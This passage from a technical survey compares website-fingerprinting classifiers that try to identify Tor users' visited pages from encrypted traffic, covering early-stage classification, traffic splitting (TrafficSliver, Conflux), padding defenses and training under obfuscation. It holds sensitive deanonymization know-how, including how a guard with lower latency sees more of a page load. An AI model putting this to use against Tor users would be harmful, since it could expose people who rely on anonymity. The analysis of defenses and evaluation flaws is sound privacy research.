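Here z is the embedding, the outer sum runs over the set P of other traces p from the same site, and the inner sum runs over traces n from different sites. The product zᵢ·zₚ measures similarity, and γ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With one trace in each sum, the loss is 0 if trace i is equally similar to both. If its similarity is 0.9 to the trace from its own site and 0.6 to the other, the loss falls to −3. Shortened and complete traces of a site carry the same label, so training also makes their embeddings more similar.

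After training, Holmes gives each site a center, which is the average of its embeddings, and a radius. The distance between a trace and a center is one minus their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Holmes finds the median distance of the site's traces from the center, and the radius is the median absolute difference between the traces' distances and that median. If five traces lie at distances 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07, the median distance is 0.04 and the radius is 0.02. Only two of the five traces are within 0.02 of the center, so the rule is strict and Holmes will often wait. If the regions of two sites overlap, Holmes shrinks both.

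When somebody loads a page, Holmes computes an embedding every 120 milliseconds from all the traffic so far. If the embedding falls inside a site's radius, Holmes predicts that site and stops. Otherwise it keeps recording for up to 80 seconds. After that, in an open world, it predicts the nearest site only if the trace lies less than 0.01 outside that site's radius, which allows for pages that have changed since training. It labels anything further away as unmonitored. Holmes therefore doesn't need examples of unmonitored sites for training.

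Holmes tries to classify a visit every 120 milliseconds for 80 seconds, so it has more than 600 chances to raise a false alarm on one unmonitored visit. Each try includes the earlier traffic, so the risk grows much more slowly than it would if the tries were independent. The open-world test in the 2024 paper doesn't measure this risk, because it cuts traces at fixed points. With 40% of the page loaded and 20 unmonitored visits for each monitored one, Holmes reached an r-precision of 95%, compared with 84% for RF and 49% for DF. R-precision doesn't show how many monitored visits a classifier missed.

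### Early classification under obfuscation

Deng and colleagues repeated their closed-world tests on traffic with four kinds of obfuscation. The table shows percent accuracy with and without obfuscation at the same stage of loading. The WTF-PAD figures for the three older classifiers are derived from the improvements that the paper reports for Holmes.

| Obfuscation | Loading time seen | DF | Var-CNN | RF | Holmes |
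|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 19 | 29 | 51 | 77 |
| Walkie-Talkie | 30% | 30 | 62 | 84 | 87 |
| None | 50% | 50 | 66 | 84 | 95 |
| WTF-PAD | 50% | 40 | 48 | 61 | 89 |

WTF-PAD protects early traffic much better than complete traffic. In 2023 tests by Shen and colleagues, it lowered RF's accuracy on whole traces by only about 2 percentage points. With half the page loaded, it lowered RF's accuracy by 23 points and Holmes's by about 6. With 40% loaded, Holmes scored 82% and all nine other classifiers scored below 45%.

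Every classifier in the table did better under Walkie-Talkie than without obfuscation, which is surprising for a defense. The comparison may be uneven because Walkie-Talkie pads a page to match a decoy. When the decoy is longer, the end of the trace consists only of dummy traffic, so the first 30% of the padded trace may contain much more than 30% of the real page. RF comes close to Holmes here, as its accuracy on complete Walkie-Talkie traces would suggest.

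For FRONT and TrafficSliver, which splits traffic over several paths, the paper reports Holmes's results as average improvements over the other nine classifiers. These averages are hard to interpret because very weak classifiers inflate them. For example, without obfuscation and with 20% of the page loaded, Holmes's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 330% higher on average, but 71% higher than RF's and 546% higher than that of TMWF, the weakest of the nine.

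The averages put a ceiling on the other classifiers' accuracy. If Holmes's accuracy averages 5.8 times theirs, theirs would be about 17% even if Holmes were perfect. The ceilings in the table are harmonic means, which give low scores more weight.

| Loading time seen | Holmes's average gain, FRONT | Ceiling for the other nine | Holmes's average gain, TrafficSliver | Ceiling for the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
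| 30% | 561% | 15% | 711% | 12% |
| 40% | 481% | 17% | 594% | 14% |
| 50% | 316% | 24% | 418% | 19% |
| 60% | 193% | 34% | 284% | 26% |

For the TrafficSliver test, Deng and colleagues split each trace over three paths and gave the classifier one of them. The classifier therefore had only the beginning of a trace that was already missing most of its packets. By these figures, the usual classifiers nearly fail on such traffic, but Holmes's large relative gain over them doesn't establish that it is accurate.

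Average accuracy can also hide sites that a classifier hardly ever recognizes. With 60% of the page loaded under WTF-PAD, Holmes had 70% precision on its worst site, while eight of the other nine classifiers had zero precision on theirs. On complete traces, RF averaged 97% but fell to 67% on its worst site, compared with 82% for Holmes.

### How much of the gain comes from Holmes's design

Deng and colleagues tested whether Holmes leads largely because it was trained on shortened traces and the other classifiers weren't. Retraining the others on traces cut at random points helped them surprisingly little. At the 40% cut, Holmes's average lead in accuracy shrank from 169% to 136%, and at 20% it was still 256%. Random cuts can produce traces that contain little beyond connection setup, which may be why they are less useful than cuts chosen for each site.

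In a second test, which gave a different impression, the researchers loaded 80 popular onion sites from 20 servers in three countries in 2023 and 2024, then replayed the recordings to each classifier. Holmes used its own rule to determine when it had enough traffic, while the others waited until their input was full or no packet had arrived for a second. The researchers also retrained RF on only 30% of its usual input length.

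| Classifier | Average time to an answer | Share of page loaded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF | 162 s | 74% | 33.7% |
| RF | 162 s | 74% | 85.0% |
| RF, 30% of input length | 52 s | 25% | 83.7% |
| Holmes | 45 s | 22% | 85.2% |

The shortened RF comes within 1.5 points of Holmes with only slightly more of the page loaded, and it does so without site-specific cuts, contrastive learning or a rule for waiting. Shortening the input lowered RF's precision by only 1.3 points, so on these recordings the first quarter of the page load already contained most of the information RF needed.

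These two results are compatible. The average over nine retrained classifiers is a poor guide to RF, which was by far the best of them before retraining. The shortened RF also trained and ran on inputs of one fixed length, whereas random cutting mixes traces of many lengths. The two tests also used different sites. Holmes has an advantage in the first comparison, but a simple change to a strong existing classifier achieves much of the same effect in the second.

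The 2024 paper varies several of Holmes's settings, and the results barely change. It doesn't remove the parts of the design one at a time, so the individual contributions of the richer input, the site-specific cuts, the contrastive training and the waiting rule remain unknown.

### Shorter input under FRONT

Without obfuscation, RF lost little accuracy when retrained on short input, but under FRONT a short input can be much more damaging. In *Local Order Matters*, Xu and colleagues' small direction-only network reached 54.6% accuracy on the first 5,000 cells of traces obfuscated with FRONT, 41.7% on the first 2,000 and 27.6% on the first 1,000. With 1,000 cells, it was less accurate than the random forest with hand-made features was with 5,000 (38.5%).

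Here the network's training and test inputs have the same length, so the loss of accuracy mostly reflects missing information, and FRONT makes that loss larger. For a page with 2,000 real packets and 2,000 dummies, the first 1,000 cells cover about 4.6 seconds and include only about 310 real packets, or about 15% of the page. Without padding, the first 1,000 cells would cover half of the page.

The sweep is limited evidence about early classification because Xu and colleagues ran it once for each length and their network ignores packet times. A fixed number of cells also covers a different share of each page, so at 1,000 cells small pages may be complete while large ones have barely begun to load.

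### Early traffic from another network

An independent test by Shadbeh and colleagues in March 2026 gave a far less favorable result for early classification. They trained five classifiers on complete page loads from a client in Australia, then tested them on only the first part of each page load from Canada. The test was open-world, with real Tor traffic as the background. They set each classifier's threshold so that it raised an alarm on 0.5% of unmonitored visits.

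DF did best, but it needed 90% of the trace to reach a recall of about 0.8. Holmes detected almost nothing at any length.

Holmes also failed this test on complete traces, so having to decide early explains little of its failure. When trained in Australia and tested in Canada on whole page loads, it had a recall of 0.004, and RF had 0.031. When Shadbeh and colleagues trained and tested both classifiers on traffic from both places, recall rose to 0.956 for Holmes and 0.968 for RF. Both classifiers depend on timing, and the delay to the guard differed greatly between the two clients.

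The onion-site recordings avoided this problem because Deng and colleagues drew training and test traces from one collection covering all their servers. The two papers therefore differ mainly in whether the observer has training traffic from a similar network, and less in their findings about Holmes's early-stage design. Shadbeh and colleagues didn't repeat the early-stage test with traffic from both places, so they didn't measure how well Holmes classifies early traffic from a familiar network.

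DF probably struggled because the traces were shortened, and it had trained only on complete ones. The change of network caused little trouble, since DF's recall on whole traces from the other network was 0.92. In the 2025 closed-world comparison, DF reached 93% accuracy with 80% of the loading time, but there it had to choose one of 95 sites. In the open world, it could also decide that an unfamiliar, shortened trace belonged to none of them. The two experiments also shortened traces differently, as Shadbeh and colleagues cut them by number of cells and Deng and colleagues by time.

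In the 2026 experiment, Shadbeh and colleagues shortened only the visits to monitored pages and left the unmonitored ones complete. An observer who decides early would see only the beginning of every visit, so the false-alarm rate at a given threshold could be higher or lower than in the test.

### Later work and ordinary encrypted traffic

Holmes still has few successors on Tor. In October 2026, the paper on SCSM by a different group, Deng and colleagues, still named Holmes as the classifier aimed at incomplete, early-stage traces. During pretraining, SCSM cuts unlabeled traces into segments, reorders them, overlays fragments from several traces and erases some stretches of time. It then learns to recognize two such mixtures as coming from the same group of traces. This might prepare a classifier for incomplete input, but the tests listed in the paper's introduction cover changes over time,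 other networks, open worlds, obfuscation and overlapping pages, not early classification.

Outside Tor, researchers often find that a few packets are enough to classify a connection. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) tested its classifier, FLARE, on the first 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 packets of each connection. Eight packets gave high accuracy on two datasets of encrypted web traffic, but more packets helped on a dataset of VPN applications and one of attacks on connected devices.

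*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) finds a similar pattern. Its classifier reached most of its full-connection score with twenty packets, but had almost no information to use with fewer than five. Results like these don't transfer to Tor, where a page load takes hundreds or thousands of equal-sized cells and the observer may have to distinguish a hundred pages that begin in much the same way.

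The same paper describes an error that can make early classification look better than it is. Suppose a classifier receives the running count of incoming packets divided by the total number of incoming packets. The invented trace has seven, so the first would have the value 1/7. An observer who has seen only that far can't know there will be seven. If researchers calculate these values on the complete trace and then shorten it, they give the classifier information about packets that haven't arrived. Dividing by a fixed constant avoids this, because shortening the trace then gives exactly the input the observer would have had.

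## Split traffic in simulation and on the Tor network

An observer who classifies a page load early misses the end of the trace. When the sender splits the traffic, an observer on one path can miss parts from anywhere in the trace and can't recover them by waiting longer.

Padding adds dummy packets but leaves every real packet visible to the observer, so a better classifier may still learn to ignore the dummies. Splitting adds no packets and hides some of the real ones from the observer.

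The protection that splitting gives depends on where the observer is. *Splitting Hairs and Network Traces* (Beckerle, Magnusson and Pulls, 2022) points out that splitting assumes the observer can't see every path. Splitting over several guards therefore doesn't work against the user's internet provider, which carries all the traffic. Sending traffic to a single guard over separate connections, such as a home and a mobile one, hides part of it from each provider but none of it from the guard.

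Using more guards also raises the chance of choosing a hostile one. If one observer runs a tenth of all guards, a client with a single guard has a 10% chance of choosing one of them, and a client with five guards has a 41% chance of choosing at least one. In most of those cases the observer sees only one of the five paths. The overall chance that it sees two or more is about 8%.

### How TrafficSliver divides a page load

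*TrafficSliver* (De la Cadena, Mitseva and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known traffic-splitting design for Tor. Its main version changes the Tor software. The client builds several circuits that start at different guards and meet at one middle relay, which merges the outgoing cells and splits the incoming ones. The client controls the split by regularly sending the relay instructions on which path to use for incoming cells. Tor cells carry no sequence numbers, so the client also sends the relay the order of the outgoing cells, and the relay holds back any that arrive too soon.

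A second version needs no change to Tor. A small program on the user's computer sends the browser's requests for different parts of a page through different guards.

In the main version, the protection depends mostly on how the client assigns cells to paths. De la Cadena and colleagues compared five schemes:

- Round robin sends each cell down the next path in turn.
- Random splitting picks a path at random for each cell.
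- Splitting by direction uses one path for outgoing cells and another for incoming ones.
- Weighted random splitting draws new probabilities for every page load, so a path might carry 60% of the cells on one visit and 5% on the next.
- Batched weighted random splitting also draws new probabilities, but sends 50 to 70 cells down a path before it picks again.

The simulation applied the schemes to 100 traces from each of 100 sites. The observer ran one guard, knew the scheme and trained on the fragments from all the paths, treating each fragment as a separate example of its site. The table gives accuracy in percent.

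| Scheme | DF, 2 paths | DF, 5 paths | k-FP, 2 paths | k-FP, 5 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 97.6 | 93.0 | 96.7 | 92.2 |
| Random | 96.0 | 90.3 | 94.5 | 86.4 |
| Weighted random | 65.9 | 42.3 | 55.0 | 40.6 |
| Batched weighted random | 31.8 | 6.6 | 33.4 | 13.5 |
| By direction, incoming path | 30.0 | – | 59.1 | – |
| By direction, outgoing path | 26.2 | – | 56.2 | – |

Round robin over five paths hides four fifths of the cells from each guard but barely protects the user, because each path carries a smaller copy of the same trace. If a page has bursts of 2, 10, 2 and 20 cells, each of two paths carries bursts of 1, 5, 1 and 10. An observer on one path sees the same proportions and can double the cell count to get the total. Random splitting adds only a little noise to this pattern.

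Weighted random splitting breaks the link between a fragment's length and the page's size, because each path's share of the traffic changes with every visit. Sending cells in batches makes classification harder still. A page of 2,000 cells makes about 33 batches, and a guard that receives a fifth of them sees about seven unbroken stretches of the page, separated by long gaps that fall in different places on each visit.

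De la Cadena and colleagues also ran the batched scheme with five paths on the live Tor network, using their own middle relays. DF reached 8.1% and k-FP 15.4%, both within 2 points of the simulated results. The simulator included delays measured on 4,073 real circuits, which may be why the results were so close.

An observer needs most of the page to do much better. In one test, the observer also knew what share of the page had passed through the guard, which a real observer would not know. Even with this advantage, k-FP's accuracy stayed below 25% until the test was restricted to fragments with more than 60% of a page's cells, and it was high only for fragments with more than 80%.

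Several guards working together can combine such fragments. DF reached 36% when the observer held two of the five paths, 66% with three, 87% with four and 97% with all five. The observer got the 36% by training DF on every possible pair of paths. When trained on fragments from single paths, DF scored only 14%.

The version without changes to Tor protected less. When it sent whole requests through two to seven guards on the live network, DF still reached 57% and k-FP 29%. When it cut single images and scripts into pieces and spread those over the paths, DF reached 72% or 76%, depending on the variant. One likely reason for the weaker protection is that this version can't separate a request from its reply, so each path keeps the timing between the two.

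### Classifiers that use time

The 2020 tests included no neural network that used packet times. In 2023 Shen and colleagues simulated TrafficSliver's two strongest schemes on the recordings from their padding experiments and retrained each classifier on split traffic.

| Classifier | No splitting | By direction | Batched weighted random |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-FP | 94.5 | 77.4 | 36.4 |
| DF | 98.4 | 20.7 | 20.0 |
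| Tik-Tok | 98.5 | 92.7 | 57.6 |
| Var-CNN | 98.9 | 95.5 | 31.1 |
| RF | 98.8 | 95.7 | 79.7 |

Splitting by direction makes DF much less accurate but barely affects the three neural networks that use time. In the invented ten-packet trace from the first section, an observer on the incoming path records packets at 120, 260, 265, 270, 430, 435 and 440 milliseconds. DF uses only packet direction, so its input is −1 seven times, followed by zeros. Every site produces a row of identical numbers, and DF can learn only from the row's length. DF's 21% is therefore roughly what a classifier can achieve from the number of cells in one direction alone.

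The incoming packets still arrive as one packet, then three together, then three more. The pauses occur while the browser sends a request and waits for the answer, so the timing on the incoming path indirectly shows when the requests went out. In RF's matrix, the row for outgoing packets is empty, but the incoming row keeps its shape. Testing this scheme only against DF would therefore make it look stronger than it is.

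Batched splitting lowers every classifier's accuracy much more, and the differences between classifiers widen. Suppose cells 1,001 to 1,060 of a page take another path. In a direction sequence, cell 1,061 and every cell after it move up 60 places. After several missing batches, few cells are in the positions DF was trained on. In RF's matrix, the missing cells lower the counts in the time slots where they would have arrived, but later cells stay in their own columns.

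Tik-Tok's input shifts like DF's, but each entry includes the packet's time, so the classifier can still work out how far into the page load the packet came. Var-CNN receives the gaps between packets, and a gap that spans a missing batch gives no information about the page. To recover the time, Var-CNN would have to add up all the gaps. This is probably why Tik-Tok beats Var-CNN by 27 points here after trailing it by 3 when the split was by direction. Shen and colleagues give a more general explanation, that the long gaps weaken the relationship between neighboring packets.

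Batched splitting brought RF down to 80% without adding data, while FRONT doubled the traffic and left RF at 93%. The schemes that held RF below 80% all delayed packets and added dummy packets.

The same scheme looked stronger in 2020, when DF reached 7% and k-FP 13% with five paths. The later test had ten times as many traces per site, and more traces help a classifier when every visit produces a different fragment. The two tests may also have used different numbers of paths, since k-FP's 2023 score is close to its 2020 score with two paths.

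### DEMUX and split traffic from two pages

Later work has targeted split traffic directly. Beckerle and colleagues presented improved classifiers for it in 2022. *DEMUX* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) reported the highest figures so far under TrafficSliver, in a test where the user loads two pages at once.

DEMUX divides the trace into 20-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, so a burst cut off at the edge of one window is usually whole in the next. For each window it records the packet directions, the number of bursts, their average size, the variation in their size and the average time between them. Three parallel networks detect patterns of different widths. A transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of its input, then connects windows that seem to belong to the same page. It compares windows by how far apart they are rather than by their position in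 the trace, which should also help when the observed path joins a page load late and everything shifts by the same amount.

The table shows the percentage of the two highest-ranked sites that were correct.

| Classifier | Two pages, no obfuscation | Two pages, TrafficSliver |
|---|---|---|
| DEMUX | 92.6 | 94.0 |
| ARES | 90.0 | 91.5 |
| Var-CNN | 72.6 | 82.6 |
| RF | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Tik-Tok | 64.7 | 57.0 |
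| DF | 60.1 | 40.1 |
| TMWF | 74.0 | 39.9 |

Four of the classifiers do better on the split traffic than on the complete traffic. Hiding packets can't make a page easier to recognize, so the difference must come mostly from the recordings. The complete traffic is a public collection made with several versions of Tor Browser. For the split traffic, Yuan and colleagues split recordings of single pages and then laid two of them on top of each other. Comparing the columns therefore doesn't show how much splitting reduces accuracy, and DEMUX's score of 94% doesn't mean that it has overcome splitting.

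Comparisons within the second column are sounder. DF and TMWF, which use the order of packets, do worst. RF holds up better, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to its counts per time slot. Var-CNN beats RF by 12 points, though it trailed RF by 49 in the 2023 test with random batches. The paper doesn't say which of TrafficSliver's schemes it used. Var-CNN's good result would fit splitting by direction better than random batches, and in that case the figures are weak evidence about random batches, the stronger scheme.

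The paper's tests of the individual parts used unobfuscated traffic from five pages at once. Removing the transformer cut the score from 95% to 57%. Comparing windows by distance raised the score by only about 1.5 points over giving the transformer no position information.

### Conflux, Tor's own splitting

Tor itself has split traffic since stable version 0.4.8.4, for speed rather than defense. Its Conflux feature is meant to make Tor faster by avoiding congested relays. The client builds two circuits through different guards and middle relays to the same exit, and the client and exit then send cells over either one.

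By default, the client and the exit prefer the path with the shortest round-trip time, as long as it has room for more data. The client chooses the path for outgoing cells, and the exit independently chooses the path for incoming ones. Both keep measuring and can switch paths. In recordings made at the client, Shadbeh and colleagues saw switches after as little as 50 kilobytes, or about 100 cells. Each guard's share of the traffic depends on how fast its path is, not on deliberate randomization.

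To find out what one guard can learn, the researchers ran a guard in Canada and had clients in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom load 112 monitored pages, at least 400 times each. They forced one of each client's two paths through their guard and let Tor choose the other as usual. The background traffic came from real Tor users and was unlabeled. They trained the classifiers on one client's traffic and tested them on the Canadian client's. The results are F1 scores, which combine recall and r-precision at r = 10.

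| Classifier | Trained on Australia | Trained on the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| k-FP | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| DF | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| RF | 0.003 | 0.55 |

DF had scored 0.94 on unsplit traffic between the Australian and Canadian clients. With its score of 0.38, it detected 29% of the monitored visits, and 56% of its alarms were correct. Splitting may not account for all of the drop, because the two experiments used different pages and ran at different times. But about 65% of the monitored traces held less than half of the page's cells, which is enough to explain a large drop.

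RF's two scores differ so much because of network delays. A round trip to the guard took 68 milliseconds from Canada, 79 from the United Kingdom and 223 from Australia. RF had already failed between Australia and Canada on unsplit traffic, so its score of 0.003 doesn't show the effect of splitting. Where the delays were similar, RF was the best classifier on split traffic, as in the simulation with random batches. Holmes, built for incomplete traces, reached only 0.36 under the same conditions.

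### Which guard sees the beginning

A guard's success depends heavily on whether it sees the start of the page load. Shadbeh and colleagues separated the traces in which both the client and the exit began on the observed path from all the others. A guard can distinguish these two groups by the order of the first few cells. This method was right 99.7% of the time when checked against the clients' records, so an observer can also identify the fragments that aren't worth classifying.

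Because Conflux prefers the faster path, a guard with a shorter delay should see the beginning of more page loads. The researchers tested this on the Canadian client by adding delay to the connections to every guard except their own. With no added delay, their guard saw the beginning of about 45% of page loads and a median of 42% of each page's cells. With 128 milliseconds added, the median share of cells rose to 76%. With 512 milliseconds, the guard saw the beginning of 96% of page loads.

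| Recall at a 0.5% false-positive rate | No added delay | 128 ms added for other guards |
|---|---|---|
| DF, all traces | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| DF, traces without the beginning | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| RF, all traces | 0.52 | 0.88 |

DF is nearly useless on a fragment that starts later in the page. With no added delay, 45% of the traces included the beginning, so DF must have recognized about 40% of those to reach 0.19 overall. At 128 milliseconds, at most 96% did, so DF must have recognized at least about 76% of those to reach 0.74. The advantage in delay gives the guard more beginnings and also makes each of them easier to classify.

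The second effect probably comes from length. Both ends prefer the path that carries the beginning, so that path tends to carry more of the rest too. TrafficSliver's results show that a fragment's share of the page matters a great deal, but the experiment didn't compare fragments of equal length with and without the beginning. It is therefore unclear how much of DF's improvement is due to the start alone.

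RF classifies later fragments better than DF. Its recall on traces without the beginning ranged from 0.33 to 0.57 across the delays, while DF's stayed below 0.1. When a direction sequence starts in the middle of a page, every cell is in an unfamiliar position, and the sequence has no timing information to correct for the shift. The surges and pauses in RF's counts are still at least partly recognizable when the first ones are missing.

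Shadbeh and colleagues call 128 milliseconds a moderate advantage that an attacker could get in practice. The difference between their Canadian and Australian clients was 155 milliseconds. A guard on the user's continent would have such a lead over one on the other side of the world, but not over another guard nearby. An observer can't choose a client's second guard, so only some clients would be exposed, but they would stay exposed for months because clients keep their guards that long.

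As a remedy, they propose a new Conflux scheduling algorithm that doesn't favor a guard for being close, but they leave its design to future work. Such an algorithm will lose some of Conflux's speed advantage, which comes from sending traffic down the faster path. Based on the evidence from TrafficSliver, random batches are the obvious candidate, but they would send part of every page down the slower path.

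### Why simulated and live results differ

Classifiers had nearly the same accuracy against TrafficSliver on the live Tor network as in the simulator, so simulating splitting doesn't in itself make results unrealistic. The two lines of research get different results because they study different ways of splitting under different conditions.

TrafficSliver draws new random weights for each page load, so no guard has a lasting advantage and one average accuracy describes them all fairly well. Under Conflux, the split depends on the relays' locations and load, so the same guard may carry the larger share on repeated visits. DF's recall ranges from 0.19 to 0.74 depending on which guard observes the traffic, so an average over guards would misrepresent both the safe users and the exposed ones.

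The simulations also favored the classifiers in some ways. They mostly used a closed world of 95 or 100 sites, and the observer trained on traffic from the same recordings. RF's 80% under random batches depends on a match in timing that was absent between Australia and Canada. However, an accuracy of 20% over 95 sites counts every fragment, including those too short to be informative. A real observer can raise an alarm only for the informative ones.

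Finally, Tor doesn't split every page load as a simulator does. Conflux falls back to a single circuit if it can't link a second one, and a client that opens many pages quickly runs out of prepared pairs. Shadbeh and colleagues had to raise the limits in their own clients from 10 linked pairs to 60 to prevent this during the recordings. After they removed spam, about 74% of the remaining circuits from real users at their guard weren't using Conflux. They attribute this to older clients, clients that had reached the limit, and visits to onion services, which Conflux doesn't support. Many of those circuits never carried a page, so the share of unsplit page loads is unknown. Any page that does load over a single circuit gives the guard the complete trace.

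## Experiments on training: obfuscated examples, augmentation and adaptation

In most of the tests so far, the observer trained the classifier on traffic with exactly the obfuscation it would later face. A real observer may know less about the sender's scheme. An observer with no knowledge of it trains on clean traffic or on traffic obfuscated with another scheme. One with partial knowledge knows the scheme but not its settings, such as how many dummies it adds, and one with full knowledge knows both. The terms "partial" and "full" come from Shen and colleagues.

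### Training on clean and on obfuscated traffic

In *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses*, Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues (2026) measured how well each kind of training carries over to other traffic. They simulated several schemes on Mathews and colleagues' recordings of ten pages from each of 95 sites. They trained a separate copy of LASERBEAK on each version of the traffic, then tested every copy on all the versions. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score about 1. Break-Pad, like Interspace, is a padding scheme for Tor's framework.

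| Training traffic | Clean | Interspace | Break-Pad | FRONT | RegulaTor | Tamaraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Interspace | 41 | 96 | 86 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Break-Pad | 31 | 19 | 97 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| FRONT | 56 | 1 | 1 | 96 | 2 | 1 |
| RegulaTor | 62 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 73 | 1 |
| Tamaraw | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 39 |

The copy trained on clean traffic fails on every scheme, but copies trained on the three padding-only schemes recognize 96% or 97% of the same page loads. Padding therefore removes almost none of the useful information, and the clean-trained copy fails on padded traffic because it differs from the training data. A test that uses only clean training traffic would make FRONT look about as strong as Tamaraw.

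Training on the wrong scheme usually helps no more than training on clean traffic. The exception is the copy trained on Interspace, which reaches 86% on Break-Pad, while the copy trained on Break-Pad reaches only 19% on Interspace. Interspace draws several of its settings at random for each page load, and this variety may explain the difference. None of the copies trained on obfuscated traffic exceeds 62% on clean traffic. An observer who doesn't know whether a user runs any scheme would therefore need to train on a mixture of traffic, and the mixed-obfuscation test of 2025 suggests that a network can learn several schemes together with little loss of accuracy.

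### Known scheme, unknown settings

Shen and colleagues trained the classifiers on a mixture of five waiting-time distributions for their WTF-PAD test, which they call a case of partial knowledge. The table gives each classifier's percentage accuracy on each distribution.

| Classifier | Normal | Beta | Gamma | Pareto | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF | 92.3 | 82.3 | 85.0 | 89.1 | 78.6 |
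| Var-CNN | 94.9 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 92.6 | 85.7 |
| Tik-Tok | 94.2 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 93.4 | 90.9 |
| RF | 97.5 | 97.4 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 97.0 |

The Weibull distribution produces shorter waits than the normal distribution, so WTF-PAD fits more dummy packets into the bursts. This lowers DF's score by 14 points and Var-CNN's by 9, while RF's barely changes.

The training mixture contained every distribution tested, so the classifiers had already seen all of these settings. It also included five padded copies of every recording, or 427,500 traces instead of 85,500. All four classifiers scored slightly higher on the normal distribution than they had after training on that distribution alone, so the extra copies probably helped.

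Pulls and colleagues tested LASERBEAK on settings it had not been trained on. They tuned each scheme twice, once for a simulated network with unlimited bandwidth and once for a network with a bottleneck, and tested each trained copy of LASERBEAK on both versions of the scheme.

| Scheme in training | Main setting | Accuracy on the same version | Accuracy on the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT, light | 18% extra data | 97 | 49 |
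| FRONT, heavy | 73% extra data | 96 | 91 |
| RegulaTor, slow | Surges start at 220 cells per second | 70 | 31 |
| RegulaTor, fast | Surges start at 1,200 cells per second | 73 | 49 |
| Tamaraw, slower | An incoming packet every 5.5 ms | 45 | 17 |
| Tamaraw, faster | An incoming packet every 5 ms | 39 | 3 |

A classifier trained on heavy FRONT padding also works well on light padding, but one trained on light padding loses about half its accuracy on heavy padding. Under RegulaTor and Tamaraw, a mismatch between training and test settings lowers accuracy in both directions. Part of the loss may come from the bottleneck, which delays packets. Interspace has no settings to tune, and accuracy on it stayed at 95% or 96% in every combination, so the bottleneck alone has little effect there. It could matter more for Tamaraw, because a small change in a constant rate adds up over a whole page load.

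### Fresh obfuscation in every round of training

An observer can produce more obfuscated examples without recording more traffic by rerunning a randomized scheme on the same recordings. Pulls and colleagues first trained for 30 passes over the recordings, with the classifiers' usual settings. They then repeated the experiment, rerunning the scheme with new random choices each time a recording came up, and stopped only when accuracy on held-out traces had not improved for 32 passes.

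When Pulls and colleagues trained DF for longer and on freshly padded examples, its accuracy rose from 59% to 92% under FRONT and from 56% to 86% under Interspace. On clean traffic, which has no padding to redraw, it rose only from 89% to 93%. Most of the gain under padding therefore probably comes from the fresh examples rather than the longer training, although they changed both at once. LASERBEAK reached 96% under both schemes, about the same as on clean traffic.

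This makes padding-only schemes look weaker than the earlier simulations did. If a new training run can easily redraw the dummy packets, the classifier learns which features stay the same across draws. Schemes that also delay packets held up better. LASERBEAK rose from 47% to 74% under RegulaTor, and from 31% to 39% under Tamaraw.

### Altered traces and learned distances

Augmentation, which means making new training examples by altering existing ones, can also imitate changes that the observer has never recorded. Bahramali, Bozorgi and Houmansadr (2023), in *Realistic Website Fingerprinting By Augmenting Network Traces*, designed NetCLR for an observer whose training traffic comes from a faster network than the user's. NetCLR receives the direction sequence and uses DF's network. It leaves the first 20 cells of each trace alone, because they mostly set up the connection, and applies one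 of three changes to the rest:

- It resizes incoming bursts of at least ten cells, to imitate changing page content. A burst of 40 cells may grow to anything up to 80 or shrink to as few as 20. Short traces only grow and very long ones only shrink.
- It splits some incoming bursts by inserting outgoing ones, because a slow circuit can produce more of Tor's control cells. It draws the sizes of the inserted bursts from about 198,000 real ones.
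- It merges up to five neighboring incoming bursts, to imitate a fast circuit with fewer control cells.

Finally, it shifts the trace by a few positions, in case the observer doesn't know where the page load began.

NetCLR first uses contrastive learning, as Holmes does, but without site labels. The network learns to place two altered versions of one trace close together and versions of different traces far apart. Since it has no labels, it also pushes apart traces of different visits to the same site. The observer then replaces the last part of the network and trains the whole network on a few labeled traces per site.

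Triplet Fingerprinting, which two of DF's designers helped to propose in 2019, learns distances from labeled traces instead. Each training example consists of an anchor trace, another trace from the same site and a trace from a different site. The usual loss for such triplets is

L = max(0, d(anchor, same site) − d(anchor, different site) + m)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a required margin. If the distances are 0.3 and 0.4 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once the trace from the other site is at least 0.5 away. The designers trained the network on 25 traces from each of 775 sites. To add new sites, the observer embeds a few traces of each and gives an unknown trace the label of its nearest neighbors. With five examples per site this reached over 92% accuracy on clean traffic.

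When Bahramali and colleagues trained on fast page loads and tested on slow ones, with five labeled traces per site, NetCLR reached 80% and Triplet Fingerprinting 64.4%. In the 2025 mixed-obfuscation test by Deng and colleagues, NetCLR reached only 65% and Triplet Fingerprinting only 58%.

Their input explains much of this, but not all. Both methods receive only packet directions, and no direction-only classifier in the test beat DF's 70%. Tik-Tok, which adds packet times to DF's network, reached 89%, so the lack of timing accounts for about 19 points. NetCLR receives the same input as DF and has the same basic network, so the 5 points by which it trails DF must come from the difference in training.

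One likely reason is that the test supplied about 1,000 traces per site, while NetCLR and Triplet Fingerprinting are meant for observers with only a few. Another is that NetCLR's augmentations resemble variation in pages and networks more than they resemble padding. It inserts outgoing bursts that look a little like a client's dummy packets, but nothing like the thousands of dummies that FRONT spreads over both directions. The test also didn't include a version of NetCLR with time-based input, which would have shown how much augmentation helps when the classifier has timing information.

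### Ten obfuscated examples per site

The case for augmentation and pretraining is stronger when labeled examples are scarce. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues, the separate group that designed SCSM, tested this on DF's recordings. They pretrained SCSM on unlabeled clean traffic, then trained it on ten labeled traces per site that had already been altered by the sender's scheme. Classifiers without pretraining trained only on those ten traces per site. The table shows F1 scores in percent, averaged over the 95 sites.

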